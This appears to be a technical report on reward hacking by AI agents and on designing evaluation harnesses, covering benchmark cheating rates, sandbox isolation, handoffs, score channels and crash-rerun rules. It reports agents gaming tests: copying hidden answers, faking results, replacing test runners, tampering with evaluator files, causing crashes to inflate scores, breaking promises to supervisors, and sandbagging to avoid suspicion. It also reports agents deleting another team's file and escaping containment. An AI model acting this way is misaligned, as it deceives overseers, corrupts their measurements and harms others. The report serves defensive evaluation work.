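Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some longer ones.

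Comprehensions are a harmless matter of style, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
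|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before this extra training, so documents saying that the grader rewards completion changed little. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise in most runs. A safety test that the model recognised as a test of honesty could have the same effect, making the model look more honest than it is.

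The growth comes from a single training run of a model that is now old, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents might also change more than the intended belief. A small gap is especially hard to interpret because the model may have failed to recall the documents while working.

### How often models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 commercial and open models on processing data, analysing logs, optimising programs and reconstructing lost records. Each task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut, and the instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. To determine whether an agent had cheated, the benchmark applied fixed rules to a log of its commands and file access. A separate program outside the agent's environment checked its answers.

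In one run, o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a folder with the evaluator's precomputed answers and copied them. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. The checker ran as designed and accepted the submission, so its verdict was authentic, but only a recomputation on hidden data exposed the invented results.

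Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its basic design and initial training with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, cheated in 0.6% of cases. All of the two models' later training differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete honestly while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models then took the shortcuts more often, with the rate rising to 19.6% for o3 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus is too small to be reliable on its own, since its original 0% was compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. But the consistent rise across models suggests that a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones. Changes to the environment, including restricting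 file access, protecting the evaluator's files and failing closed, cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no effect on task success.

All of Thaman's models have newer successors. The most recent rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. InternetUA (2026), in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, a news report in Ukrainian, adds figures for several models:

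| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where a model may attack only certain targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes attempted to cheat, and that cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

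### Why the rates are hard to compare

The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. METR measured two rates for o3 that differ more than fortyfold, and Thaman's 11.8% lies between them. The rates depend on how hard the tasks are to solve honestly and which shortcuts they offer, so none of the three can be taken as o3's cheating rate in general.

The tests also count different things as cheating. Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, crossing other boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Authenticating verdicts would not address this serious failure. In Thaman's results, the most common kinds of cheating were skipping or faking required steps (31%) and using leaked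 information (24%), both ahead of tampering with the evaluator.

An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model with an average cheating rate of 4% over 25 scenarios might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others. In the second case, a developer whose pipeline resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before their shared record contained any submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Testing agents alone could miss this effect.

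Detection is another source of error. AISI used a language model to search for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can recognise when an agent takes one. This makes the count more dependable, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

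### Do models that cheat want reward?

High cheating rates don't by themselves show that models pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner (2022) for the point that a model can consistently take actions that earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or even having an internal concept of reward. The model doesn't need to see the number that the training algorithm acts on. If an agent once passed by marking a difficult test to be skipped, training makes it more likely to skip difficult tests, in the same way that training can teach it to indent code.

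Much of the evidence fits this account. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the cheating runs with visible reasoning included an explicit justification, and models often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. One reasoned that checking a folder of metadata would be quicker than scanning the logs. AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating at all. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary evidence that training a model on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can make the model do it more or less often. A model might therefore cheat partly because it has learned that similar models cheat.

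Habit is a weaker explanation for the grader gap. A habit of editing test files would not lead a model to prefer comprehensions when it learns that the grader favours them, especially if it has also learned that users want the opposite. The late o3 checkpoint and the gpt-oss-120b hacker both shifted towards the grader's preference in this situation, so they must have represented the grader in some form and acted on what they had learned about it. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader.

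These results refute the stronger claim that trained models never pursue reward, but Turner argues only that they need not. The Kimi K2.5 hacker supports this, since it learned to edit tests while its grader gap reached only 15 points. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, likewise stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. The gap also can't be used to tell why a model seeks reward. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification.

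Hacker-Opus is the clearest candidate for a model whose goal is reward, at least within an episode. It wrote about satisfying the grader, took extreme measures to do so, and behaved well when no grader was visible. A large set of habits triggered only by visible graders could produce much of this behavior, but those habits would have to generalize to attacks in simulations that differed greatly from the training tasks.

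The distinction affects what a secure harness can achieve. An agent that edits tests out of habit may continue after the harness stops accepting the results. A reward-seeker has a reason to stop only if it believes the checks work, and it also has a reason to look for a route they don't cover. Højmark and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An evaluator could score that submission correctly and sign the result, but the signature would not show that the model had accessed the answers.

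## Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change and connect to. Developers usually run an agent in a sandbox to protect everything outside it. To authenticate verdicts, they must also protect the evaluator from the agent's actions inside the sandbox. If the agent can edit the test program before the test runs, a signature on the result confirms only what the edited program printed.

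### Six isolation measures

On task 17, the developer can hide the tests by having the harness copy them into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for benchmark writers, warns that an agent can generally read anything built into its environment beforehand. Late copying isn't enough if the agent has left a program running that can change the tests when they arrive. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore stops leftover programs before grading and copies in its rubric only after the agent's turn ends.

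A read-only mount lets the agent read a folder without changing it. This suits files the agent needs to see, such as the library's visible tests. However, the agent can still alter the software that runs those tests, for example the Python interpreter or a testing package.

Agents often run as root, the account with full control over an environment. If the agent runs as an unprivileged user instead, the operating system can deny it access to root's files. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* advises against this, because struggling with permissions makes a task hard in uninteresting ways. The objection is strong for a task like configuring a server but weaker for task 17, since repairing a library rarely requires root.

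System-call limits restrict the requests a program can make to the operating system. Developers usually also remove the program's special privileges. Both measures make it harder for the agent to break out of its container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host machine's operating system.

A network block stops the agent from downloading answers. Ghosh puts the agent's container on a network with no route to the internet and adds a filter that rejects every connection except those to the task's own services. The agent can't act until the filter is in place. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, instead gives agents internet access so that they can use all their tools. Its developers ask agents not to look up solutions and call this request "surprisingly effective", but it doesn't block access to solutions. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes separate network settings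 for the agent and the evaluator, which don't need the same access.

The most thorough of the six measures is to run the evaluator in its own environment, which receives only a declared list of files. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks, added this option in May 2026, and its current documentation lists it as the default. If the agent has replaced its Python interpreter, the replacement isn't copied to the evaluator with the patch. However, because the evaluator receives only files, it can't check whether the agent left a server running correctly. Apart from security, separation also lets the developer install the evaluator's software in advance and lets Terminal-Bench grade saved files again after correcting an evaluator.

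### Protecting the evaluation code and the test data

Atinafu and Cohen tested what happens when a developer protects only part of the evaluation. Their agents worked on credit-risk prediction, image classification and sentiment classification. Each run produced a reported metric, normally from the evaluation script in the agent's workspace, and a true metric, from a reference script applied to the trained model. Unlike a better model, an edited evaluation script raises the reported metric without raising the true one.

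They compared four regimes. A scripted attacker tried in every run both to alter the evaluation and to read the test data during training:

| Regime | Altering the evaluation | Reading test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Succeeded in every run | Succeeded in every run |
| Scoring with a pristine copy outside the workspace | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every run |
| No access to test data in training | Succeeded in every run | Never succeeded |
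| Both protections | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Each regime had 120 runs per model, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, though the protections should block these particular attacks every time.

The agents that were not told to cheat made no logged attempts to read the test data during training, so the pristine copy alone was enough for them. A developer who tested only these agents might have left the test data unprotected, and a different agent could then have used it.

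Comparing the two metrics is a useful check but can raise false alarms. In unprotected runs with a control agent that made no edits, the metrics still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. Atinafu and Cohen classify such cases as inconclusive without other evidence of tampering. The true metric is also less reliable when the evaluation is unlocked, because the agent can then edit the reference script too.

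Full protection added about 2% to the median running time of the control agent. With the ordinary agents, scoring from the pristine copy added 25–31%, which the paper attributes to these agents triggering more evaluations and therefore more trusted checks. That is a lot of extra time for a training run with thousands of attempts. The overhead might be different for current agents, since the experiment used two small open models. The file log could also miss reads by programs that the agent's code started, so there may have been attempts even where none were logged.

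Thaman's protections also worked best together. On their own, stronger boundaries around the evaluator cut the cheating rate by 41.5%, and limiting file access cut it by 36.9%. Each was less than half of the combined reduction.

### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

To choose between measures, a developer has to know which weaknesses each one removes. Zheng and colleagues derived seven conditions from known attacks on benchmarks. They traced how the agent had influenced the score in each attack, and put two attacks under the same condition only if they crossed the same boundary and required the same repair. On task 17, the conditions are:

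1. Secrecy: the agent can't see the hidden tests or their answers.
2. Control: the agent can't change anything that belongs to the evaluator.
3. Handoff: only the declared patch passes from the agent to the evaluator.
4. Score source: the harness reads the score from the evaluator's own output.
5. Failure handling: a crash, a timeout or a skipped test never counts as a pass.
6. Release and reset: logs, feedback and leftover files don't reveal protected information or carry over into another run.
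7. Meaning: a pass shows that the agent repaired the bug in the way the task intended.

Some of these conditions go beyond authentication. An agent that reads the hidden tests breaks the secrecy condition, but the verdict on its patch can still be authentic. The meaning condition concerns whether the verdict is right. The score-source condition comes closest to addressing who gave the verdict.

Their monitoring system, BenchShield, checks the first six conditions with a formal model of a run's lifecycle, from set-up to the release of results. The model keeps track of the current stage and of a few facts, such as which protected files the agent has seen or changed, what has crossed the handoff, and where the score came from. Six kinds of event update these facts:

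- the agent gains sight of something
- it changes something
- a declared file crosses the handoff
- the evaluator runs
- the harness reads a score
- the harness releases information

A state is bad if it breaks any of the six conditions.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely enough that a program can search through their possible states. The search confirmed that a safe configuration never reaches a bad state and that an honest agent can still finish, since a model that forbade everything would be safe but useless. The search also had to find a path to a bad state when a weakness was switched on. These checks show that the model is consistent, but not that a real container enforces its file permissions, so BenchShield needs separate evidence from the machines.

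Applying the model to a task requires a description of who may see and change what. In one task, the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. The description lets the agent see the records, forbids access to the true groupings, and allows one file of proposed groupings to cross the handoff. It leaves a reviewer to decide whether the agent inferred the groupings from the records or copied them.

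BenchShield can use this description to look for weaknesses before any agent runs. It traces how agent-controlled data, protected information, failures and old files could reach the score or the agent. Over five attempts per task, it found between 77% and 100% of the complete exploit routes that human annotators had identified, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier scanner, found between 23% and 94% with the same model.

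### A corpus of recorded exploits

The human-labelled exploits come from a corpus of 456 runs that Zheng and colleagues selected from more than 31,000 public runs. Three annotators reviewed each run independently. They found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%) and divided it into 419 episodes, each of which is one route to a false score, including any retries. Eighty runs contained more than one episode.

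The 69% (314 of 456 runs) isn't a base rate, though the paper cites it as confirmation of the scale of the problem. The selection required complete records and included exploits that people had deliberately elicited. Only 73 of the 456 runs came from the 31,482 public runs of SkillsBench and ClawsBench, two benchmarks of agents at work. The other 383 came from public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, and Terminal-Bench uses runs by a "cheating agent" in its task reviews to find weaknesses. Dividing 314 by 31,000 gives about 1%, but that isn't a base rate either, because nobody labelled the remaining runs in the same way.

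The corpus is more useful for studying how exploits work. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Inspecting the environment at the start of a run would miss the exploit itself, though it could find the weakness that later allowed it.

Many exploits combine several weaknesses. Of the 110 episodes that began and ended with different weaknesses, 106 broke more than one condition. In the most common combination, the agent gained control of something that belonged to the evaluator, and the harness then took the score from an untrusted source. Reading protected information often began a chain but rarely completed one, because the agent still had to turn that information into a score. Fixing one weakness can therefore stop a chain if the agent has no other way to complete it.

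### What each measure removes

Zheng and colleagues then asked which of these exploits each isolation measure would have blocked on its own. They counted by task package (a task's files and settings). A package counts as exposed on a condition if a recorded exploit broke that condition, and a measure removes the exposure only if it blocks every such exploit.

| Measure used alone | Exposed packages it removes |
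|---|---|
| Separate evaluator environment | 82–95% on each of secrecy, control, handoff and score source |
| Hidden evaluator files | Most of what the separate environment achieves for secrecy |
| Unprivileged user | About half on secrecy and on control |
| Read-only task files | About a third on control |
| System-call and privilege limits | About 2% |
| Network block | About 2% |

The separate environment was also the only measure that affected release and reset. The other measures left several routes open. With read-only task files, for example, agents could still alter installed packages, write through a running service, or put the exploit in the submission.

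None of the six measures affected failure handling or the meaning of a result. Both depend on how the harness and the evaluator interpret the result, not on where the evaluator runs.

The 2% figures are specific to this corpus, in which nearly all the exploits were local, and don't show that agents can't escape a container. In one run, an agent without root access discovered that the service managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password. The agent used this service to place its answer in a protected results folder. The evaluator rejected the answer, but every benchmark on that configuration has the same weakness, which can't be seen in the task's files. Developers can't assume that containment will hold. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and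 datasets.

The percentages in the table come from an analysis of past exploits, so no agent had a chance to respond to the new defences. An agent that finds one route blocked may try another.

### How agents attack a separate evaluator

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this with new attacks. For each of 102 command-line tasks, they moved the evaluator into an environment separate from the agent's and told three models to get full marks without doing the task. Some attackers knew only the task, while others could also read the evaluator's code and the list of files that would be passed to it. An attack counted as successful if it earned full marks and a language-model judge confirmed that it was a cheat.

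| Attacker | Evaluator unknown: shared environment | Evaluator unknown: separate environment | Evaluator known: shared environment | Evaluator known: separate environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 82.4% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |

Separating the evaluator from the agent more than halved the success rate of two attackers when they didn't know the evaluator, but made little difference once they knew it. Separation worked best against publicly known tricks, most of which replace a program that the evaluator relies on. Given a list of these tricks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of attempts in the shared environment and 18.3% in the separate one. Separation didn't make the tasks harder to solve honestly. Claude Opus 5 solved 93.1% of them honestly in the shared environment and 94.4%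 in the separate one.

Informed attackers had high success rates partly because the automatic conversion usually handed off the agent's whole working directory, including files that the evaluator didn't need. In a task about repairing Astropy, a library for astronomers, the agent's copies of the tests were carried into the new environment and could replace the genuine ones. After an automated process repaired the evaluators and their handoffs, Claude Opus 5's informed success rate fell to 63.1%, compared with 86.6% when the process couldn't change the handoffs.

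Even 63.1% is high. An agent that knows exactly what the evaluator checks can satisfy those checks without doing the task, even without access to the evaluator's environment. Hiding the evaluator's code helps, but feedback during training may gradually reveal what the evaluator checks.

### What the handoff lets through

As in the Lean case, an agent's submission can undermine even a separate evaluator. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The submitted program also altered the evaluator's description of the robot, making it almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would satisfy the physics checks. The program made this change when the evaluator ran it with permission to write to that description. The agent itself had changed nothing that belonged to the evaluator.

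Submissions that look like data can cause the same problem, because some file formats can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. The annotators repeatedly found evaluators that loaded files in these formats from agents.

A submission can also be harmless to the evaluator but prove nothing about the agent's work. In the billing task, one agent found the task's public source files online, downloaded the true customer groupings, and converted them into the required format. Its submission was correct and passed all ten tests. Neither the separate environment nor inspection of the submitted file could reveal where the answer came from.

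These cases suggest that the handoff should list individual files rather than whole directories, and that the evaluator should supply its own copies of tests, settings and packages. For task 17, the agent would submit changes only to the library's source code, and the evaluator would apply them to a clean copy. Plain data in a fixed format is safer than code, but not every task allows it. Terminal-Bench tasks, for example, produce compiled programs, formal proofs and images of whole virtual machines.

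If the evaluator has to run submitted code, it can do so inside another sandbox. Ghosh runs the code as a user with almost no rights, in a restricted area that contains only the code and a Python interpreter. The hidden test cases and the scoring program stay outside. Each test case runs in its own process, which can return only an answer, so printing a message that looks like a passing result has no effect. In the robot task, a similar arrangement would have kept the submitted program from reaching the evaluator's copy of the robot.

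A handoff can also be too narrow. Zeng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to build a command-line image classifier. An automated repair reduced the handoff from the whole working directory to the expected output files. All 11 known solutions still passed, but a new honest solution failed because its launcher relied on a program file that wasn't included. Adding the file solved the problem. A developer who narrows a handoff should therefore test it on fresh solutions as well as old ones, or the evaluator may reject good work because of how the agent organised its files.

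The order of collection matters when some of the evidence lies outside the agent's container. For example, a task may ask the agent to update a database that runs in its own container. Harbor's *Artifact Collection* describes how the harness copies the declared files from the agent's container, stops that container, and then saves the contents of the database. Programs that the agent left running therefore can't interfere with the save. The harness also lists what it collected and from where. A missing file doesn't stop the run, so the evaluator has to reject the result if a file it needs is missing.

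### Separating exposed tasks from dishonest runs

A weakness in a task doesn't show that a particular agent exploited it. In the billing task, one agent copied the answers while another worked them out from the records, and both got full marks. Discarding every run on an exposed task would waste the honest work, but accepting every run would reward the copying.

BenchShield therefore examines each run and gives one of four findings:

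- checked: the run satisfied the conditions
- exposed: the task has a weakness, but there is no evidence that the agent used it
- violation: the agent used or attempted a forbidden route
- inconclusive: the evidence is missing or contradictory

It relies mainly on records from the harness, such as which files the evaluator received and where the score came from. Language-model auditors judge questions that these records can't settle, including whether a submission fulfills the task's purpose. The auditors can flag a run but can't alter the records.

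Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs. BenchShield reached a conclusion on 126 of them (87.5%) and was right about 121 of those (96%). Counting the inconclusive runs as errors would lower its accuracy to 84%.

| Type of run | Checked | Exposed | Violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on a safe task | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on an exposed task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

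The test was easier than real monitoring in some respects. The honest runs on safe tasks used reference solutions, those on exposed tasks were guided towards an honest route, and the exploits were replayed from recordings.

A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome did much worse. On 40 runs, its judgements were right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as exploits. The comparison with 96% isn't exact, because this detector judged a different sample and couldn't answer "inconclusive". Still, the low accuracy is a reason not to rely on transcripts alone. They leave out much of the relevant evidence, including whether the evaluator used a file that the agent had altered.

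The checks based on harness records take less than two minutes and need no language model. With the auditors, examining a run costs $5 to $10, which would be expensive to do for every attempt in a large training run.

A harness could use these findings to decide which scores to accept. If it had accepted both the checked and the exposed runs in this test, it would have let through 2 of the 60 exploits and rejected 13 of the 50 honest runs on exposed tasks. Accepting only the checked runs would have stopped every exploit but rejected all 50 of those honest runs. Removing the weaknesses from the tasks would avoid this tradeoff.

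## Separate channels for instructions, work and verdicts

Even when the evaluator runs in its own environment, the harness has to send it the agent's work and collect a score, and the agent can interfere with both transfers. If the agent can write to the place where the harness reads the score, it can supply a score itself. If the evaluator is a language model, the agent's work can contain text that the model treats as instructions.

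### Where the harness reads the score

On task 17, the harness could collect the 0.4 in several ways, and different programs can write to each source:

| Source of the score | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| A file in the workspace | The evaluator, the agent and any program the agent left running |
| The evaluator's printed output | The evaluator and any code it runs, including the patch |
| The exit code of the test program | The test program and any code that runs inside it, including the patch |
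| A direct reply from the evaluator's own process, with the patch running in a different process | Only the evaluator |

A verdict is easiest to forge when it is stored in a file in the workspace. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend the same program over many steps, lists attacks that worked against early versions of its evaluators. In one, a background process overwrote the reward file with a reward of 1, and the step passed. The benchmark now sends the score through a channel that the agent can't write to.

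Printed output is safe only if no untrusted code can print. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a system that generates tasks for computer-use agents, requires each scoring script to print the reward as its last line. This works for a script that opens the agent's spreadsheet and checks the cells. On task 17, however, the test program has to run the patch, which can also print lines. A test report is also unreliable if the agent can replace the software that writes it. In another attack on *Multi-step SWE*, a planted file replaced a standard Java test runner and reported every test as passing.

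An exit code is the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends, with zero meaning success. Test programs usually return a nonzero code both when a test fails and when something crashes, so the exit code alone doesn't distinguish a score of 0.4 from a crash. Prime Intellect, whose Verifiers library runs agent tasks for training and evaluation, gives a valid reward file, which contains the evaluator's score, priority over a nonzero exit code. An evaluator can therefore report 0.4 even when some tests fail, but a score written before a crash also counts, so the evaluator should write its score last.

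Verifiers also deletes old reward files before it grades in a separate environment. Its documentation gives two rules for an invalid reward file. The general rule is that grading fails, but the section on separate environments describes a fallback to a plain text file. Failing is safer because a fallback creates a second file to protect.

Ideally, the evaluator computes the score in a process that the agent's code can't enter, then returns it directly to the harness. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for data-science agents, the evaluator runs the agent's model on validation data, computes the metric privately and returns only the number.

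### Safeguards in a shared container

*sudo L7* shows how to protect the score when the evaluator works in the agent's own container. Its evaluator is a language-model agent that reads the transcript, runs the code and judges the attempt against a hidden rubric. In most tasks the harness also runs tests, but their output is only evidence for the evaluator and never becomes the score. If the agent has doctored the tests, the evaluator sees those edits next to the results. The design has several other safeguards:

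- The harness takes the grade from the evaluator's own output, not from a file the agent could modify. It also checks the hash of the evaluator program, a kind of digital fingerprint, against the official release.
- It stops the agent's leftover programs before grading, again after the tests and again when the evaluator finishes.
- The evaluator ignores instruction files that the agent left in the workspace, such as AGENTS.md, which coding tools often read automatically.
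- The step that records the agent's changes doesn't trust the repository's Git settings, which could otherwise hide an edit.
- Tags mark the test output as data in case it imitates the grading instructions.
- The harness flags suspicious signs, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading.

The evaluator marks each criterion as a pass, a partial or a fail without access to the criterion's severity. The harness applies the severities afterwards and passes the attempt only if every criterion at the two highest severity levels received a pass. The final decision therefore follows a fixed rule, and the developer can change that rule without regrading the attempts.

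A hash check inside the agent's container is only as reliable as the software that computes the hash. An agent with full control of the container might alter that software too, so a separate environment is safer where the task allows one.

### What a crash should count as

Suppose an agent honestly succeeds on 40% of tasks and makes scoring crash whenever it would otherwise fail. If the harness drops the crashed runs, it averages only the successes and reports a mean score of 1.0, instead of the 0.4 it would report if it counted crashes as zeros.

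The agent gains even if it can't crash every failure. Let $p$ be its honest success rate and $c$ the share of its failures that it turns into crashes. If the harness drops crashed runs, then

$$\text{measured mean} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, the measured mean is 0.57.

Dropping crashed attempts from training teaches the agent to cause crashes. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, then make the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. This penalizes honest failures but not dropped crashes, so the agent gradually replaces honest failures with crashes as well as successes.

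Counting crashes as zeros removes this incentive but penalises honest agents for random faults. If faults hit 5% of runs, the agent's score falls from 0.4 to 0.38. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, filtered out infrastructure failures that made up roughly 27% of the original trials. Counting that many runs as zeros would lower the score from 0.4 to 0.29. Faults can also distort comparisons between models, for example if one model's provider has more outages.

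In training, one scoring fault can affect several attempts. Suppose an agent solves a task in all four of its attempts, but scoring breaks on the last one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Training then makes the first three attempts more likely and the fourth much less likely, although all four were equally good. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, found this problem in the version of Verifiers they examined in April 2026, where an error in the reward function produced a zero that entered the group average.

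Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. One repository had two scoring paths and was counted twice, making 51 entries. Of these, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 included serious failures in the score without marking them, and 9 logged failures but didn't report them next to the score. A single harness can also treat similar failures differently. They report that SWE-bench counted a container failure as a failed task but removed an empty patch from the total. Under that rule, an agent could raise its score by submitting an empty patch when it expected to fail.

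Failing closed applies when a verdict is missing, but if the agent runs out of time, the evaluator can still grade the work it left behind. Terminal-Bench does this, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs that it grades are passes. *QwenGyre* (2026), a training system for very long tasks, also scores preserved work after a timeout. Its evaluator returns a score, whether the score is valid, and a reference to the state it assessed. If the system can't get a valid score within a set budget, it excludes the run from training. Excluding runs is safe only if the agent can't prevent valid scoring.

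A verdict can also be missing because of how an agent ends its run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains that some evaluators start only when the agent takes a particular closing action. An agent that finishes another way may never be graded, and harnesses usually record the missing grade as a failure. The zero then results from a fault in the harness, even though the harness failed closed.

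Developers can test whether an evaluator fails closed by giving it worthless work. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, tested its evaluators with an empty folder and with files full of invalid data. The evaluators gave every reference solution full marks, but they also gave some credit for the empty folder on 22 tasks and for the invalid files on 23. The credit never exceeded 0.25, and some of it was for leaving inputs unchanged, which requires no work. In a training run, even that small reward could be worth pursuing on a task the agent rarely solves.

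### When a rerun is safe

Rerunning crashed tasks gives an agent another chance to succeed, although it seems to avoid penalizing the agent for random faults. The table shows, for each of four rules, the measured mean of an agent whose honest success rate is 0.4.

| Rule for crashed runs | Honest agent, 5% random faults | Agent crashes half its failures | Agent crashes all its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
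| Drop them | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Count them as 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rerun once, then count as 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Rerun until the evaluator gives a score | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Unlimited reruns are as easy to exploit as dropping the crashes. Even one rerun raises the mean to 0.64 for an agent that can crash at will. A rerun is therefore safe only when the agent could not have caused the fault, and several recent projects have rules that help to ensure this:

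- The harness identifies the cause from its own records. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives every run exactly one reason for ending, using a fixed rule and the log of requests. It reruns infrastructure failures once with the same random seed.
- The rule ignores the outcome. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a run with a connection error in the vision service is inconclusive whether the robot succeeded or failed. The project adopted this rule after an agent correctly answered that vision was down and received a failing grade.
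- The harness keeps the original. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) records each rerun beside the run it replaces, so a reader can check whether the reruns favoured one agent.
- The harness limits retries and doesn't repeat actions with consequences. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) retries brief connection errors but never automatically repeats a consequential action, such as a payment that may already have gone through.

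*sudo L7* is more lenient. It discards and reruns any attempt that reaches the five-hour limit or ends in an agent or infrastructure error, even if the evaluator has already graded it. If no rerun gives a valid grade, it leaves the attempt out of the pass rate. This may be reasonable for a leaderboard, where models have no chance to learn the rule, but in training an agent could learn to stall whenever an attempt is going badly.

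Reruns can also inflate scores when the faults are accidental. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on 25 games, with a median running time of more than four hours per game. A struggling agent usually takes longer, so an outage is more likely to interrupt it. Suppose outages interrupt 5% of runs that would have succeeded and 20% of those that would have failed. If the true success rate is 0.4, rerunning the interrupted runs until they finish gives a measured mean of 0.44.

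To avoid this bias, the study discarded the whole block of 25 games if any game had an unrecoverable fault. This happened once, when the host machine rebooted. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applied the same policy and replaced five blocks or batches. The policy works for a one-off event like a reboot, because the new block replaces the quick successes along with the interrupted runs. It doesn't help if faults occur independently in each run, because a block then counts only if all its runs avoid a fault, and the results still favour short runs.

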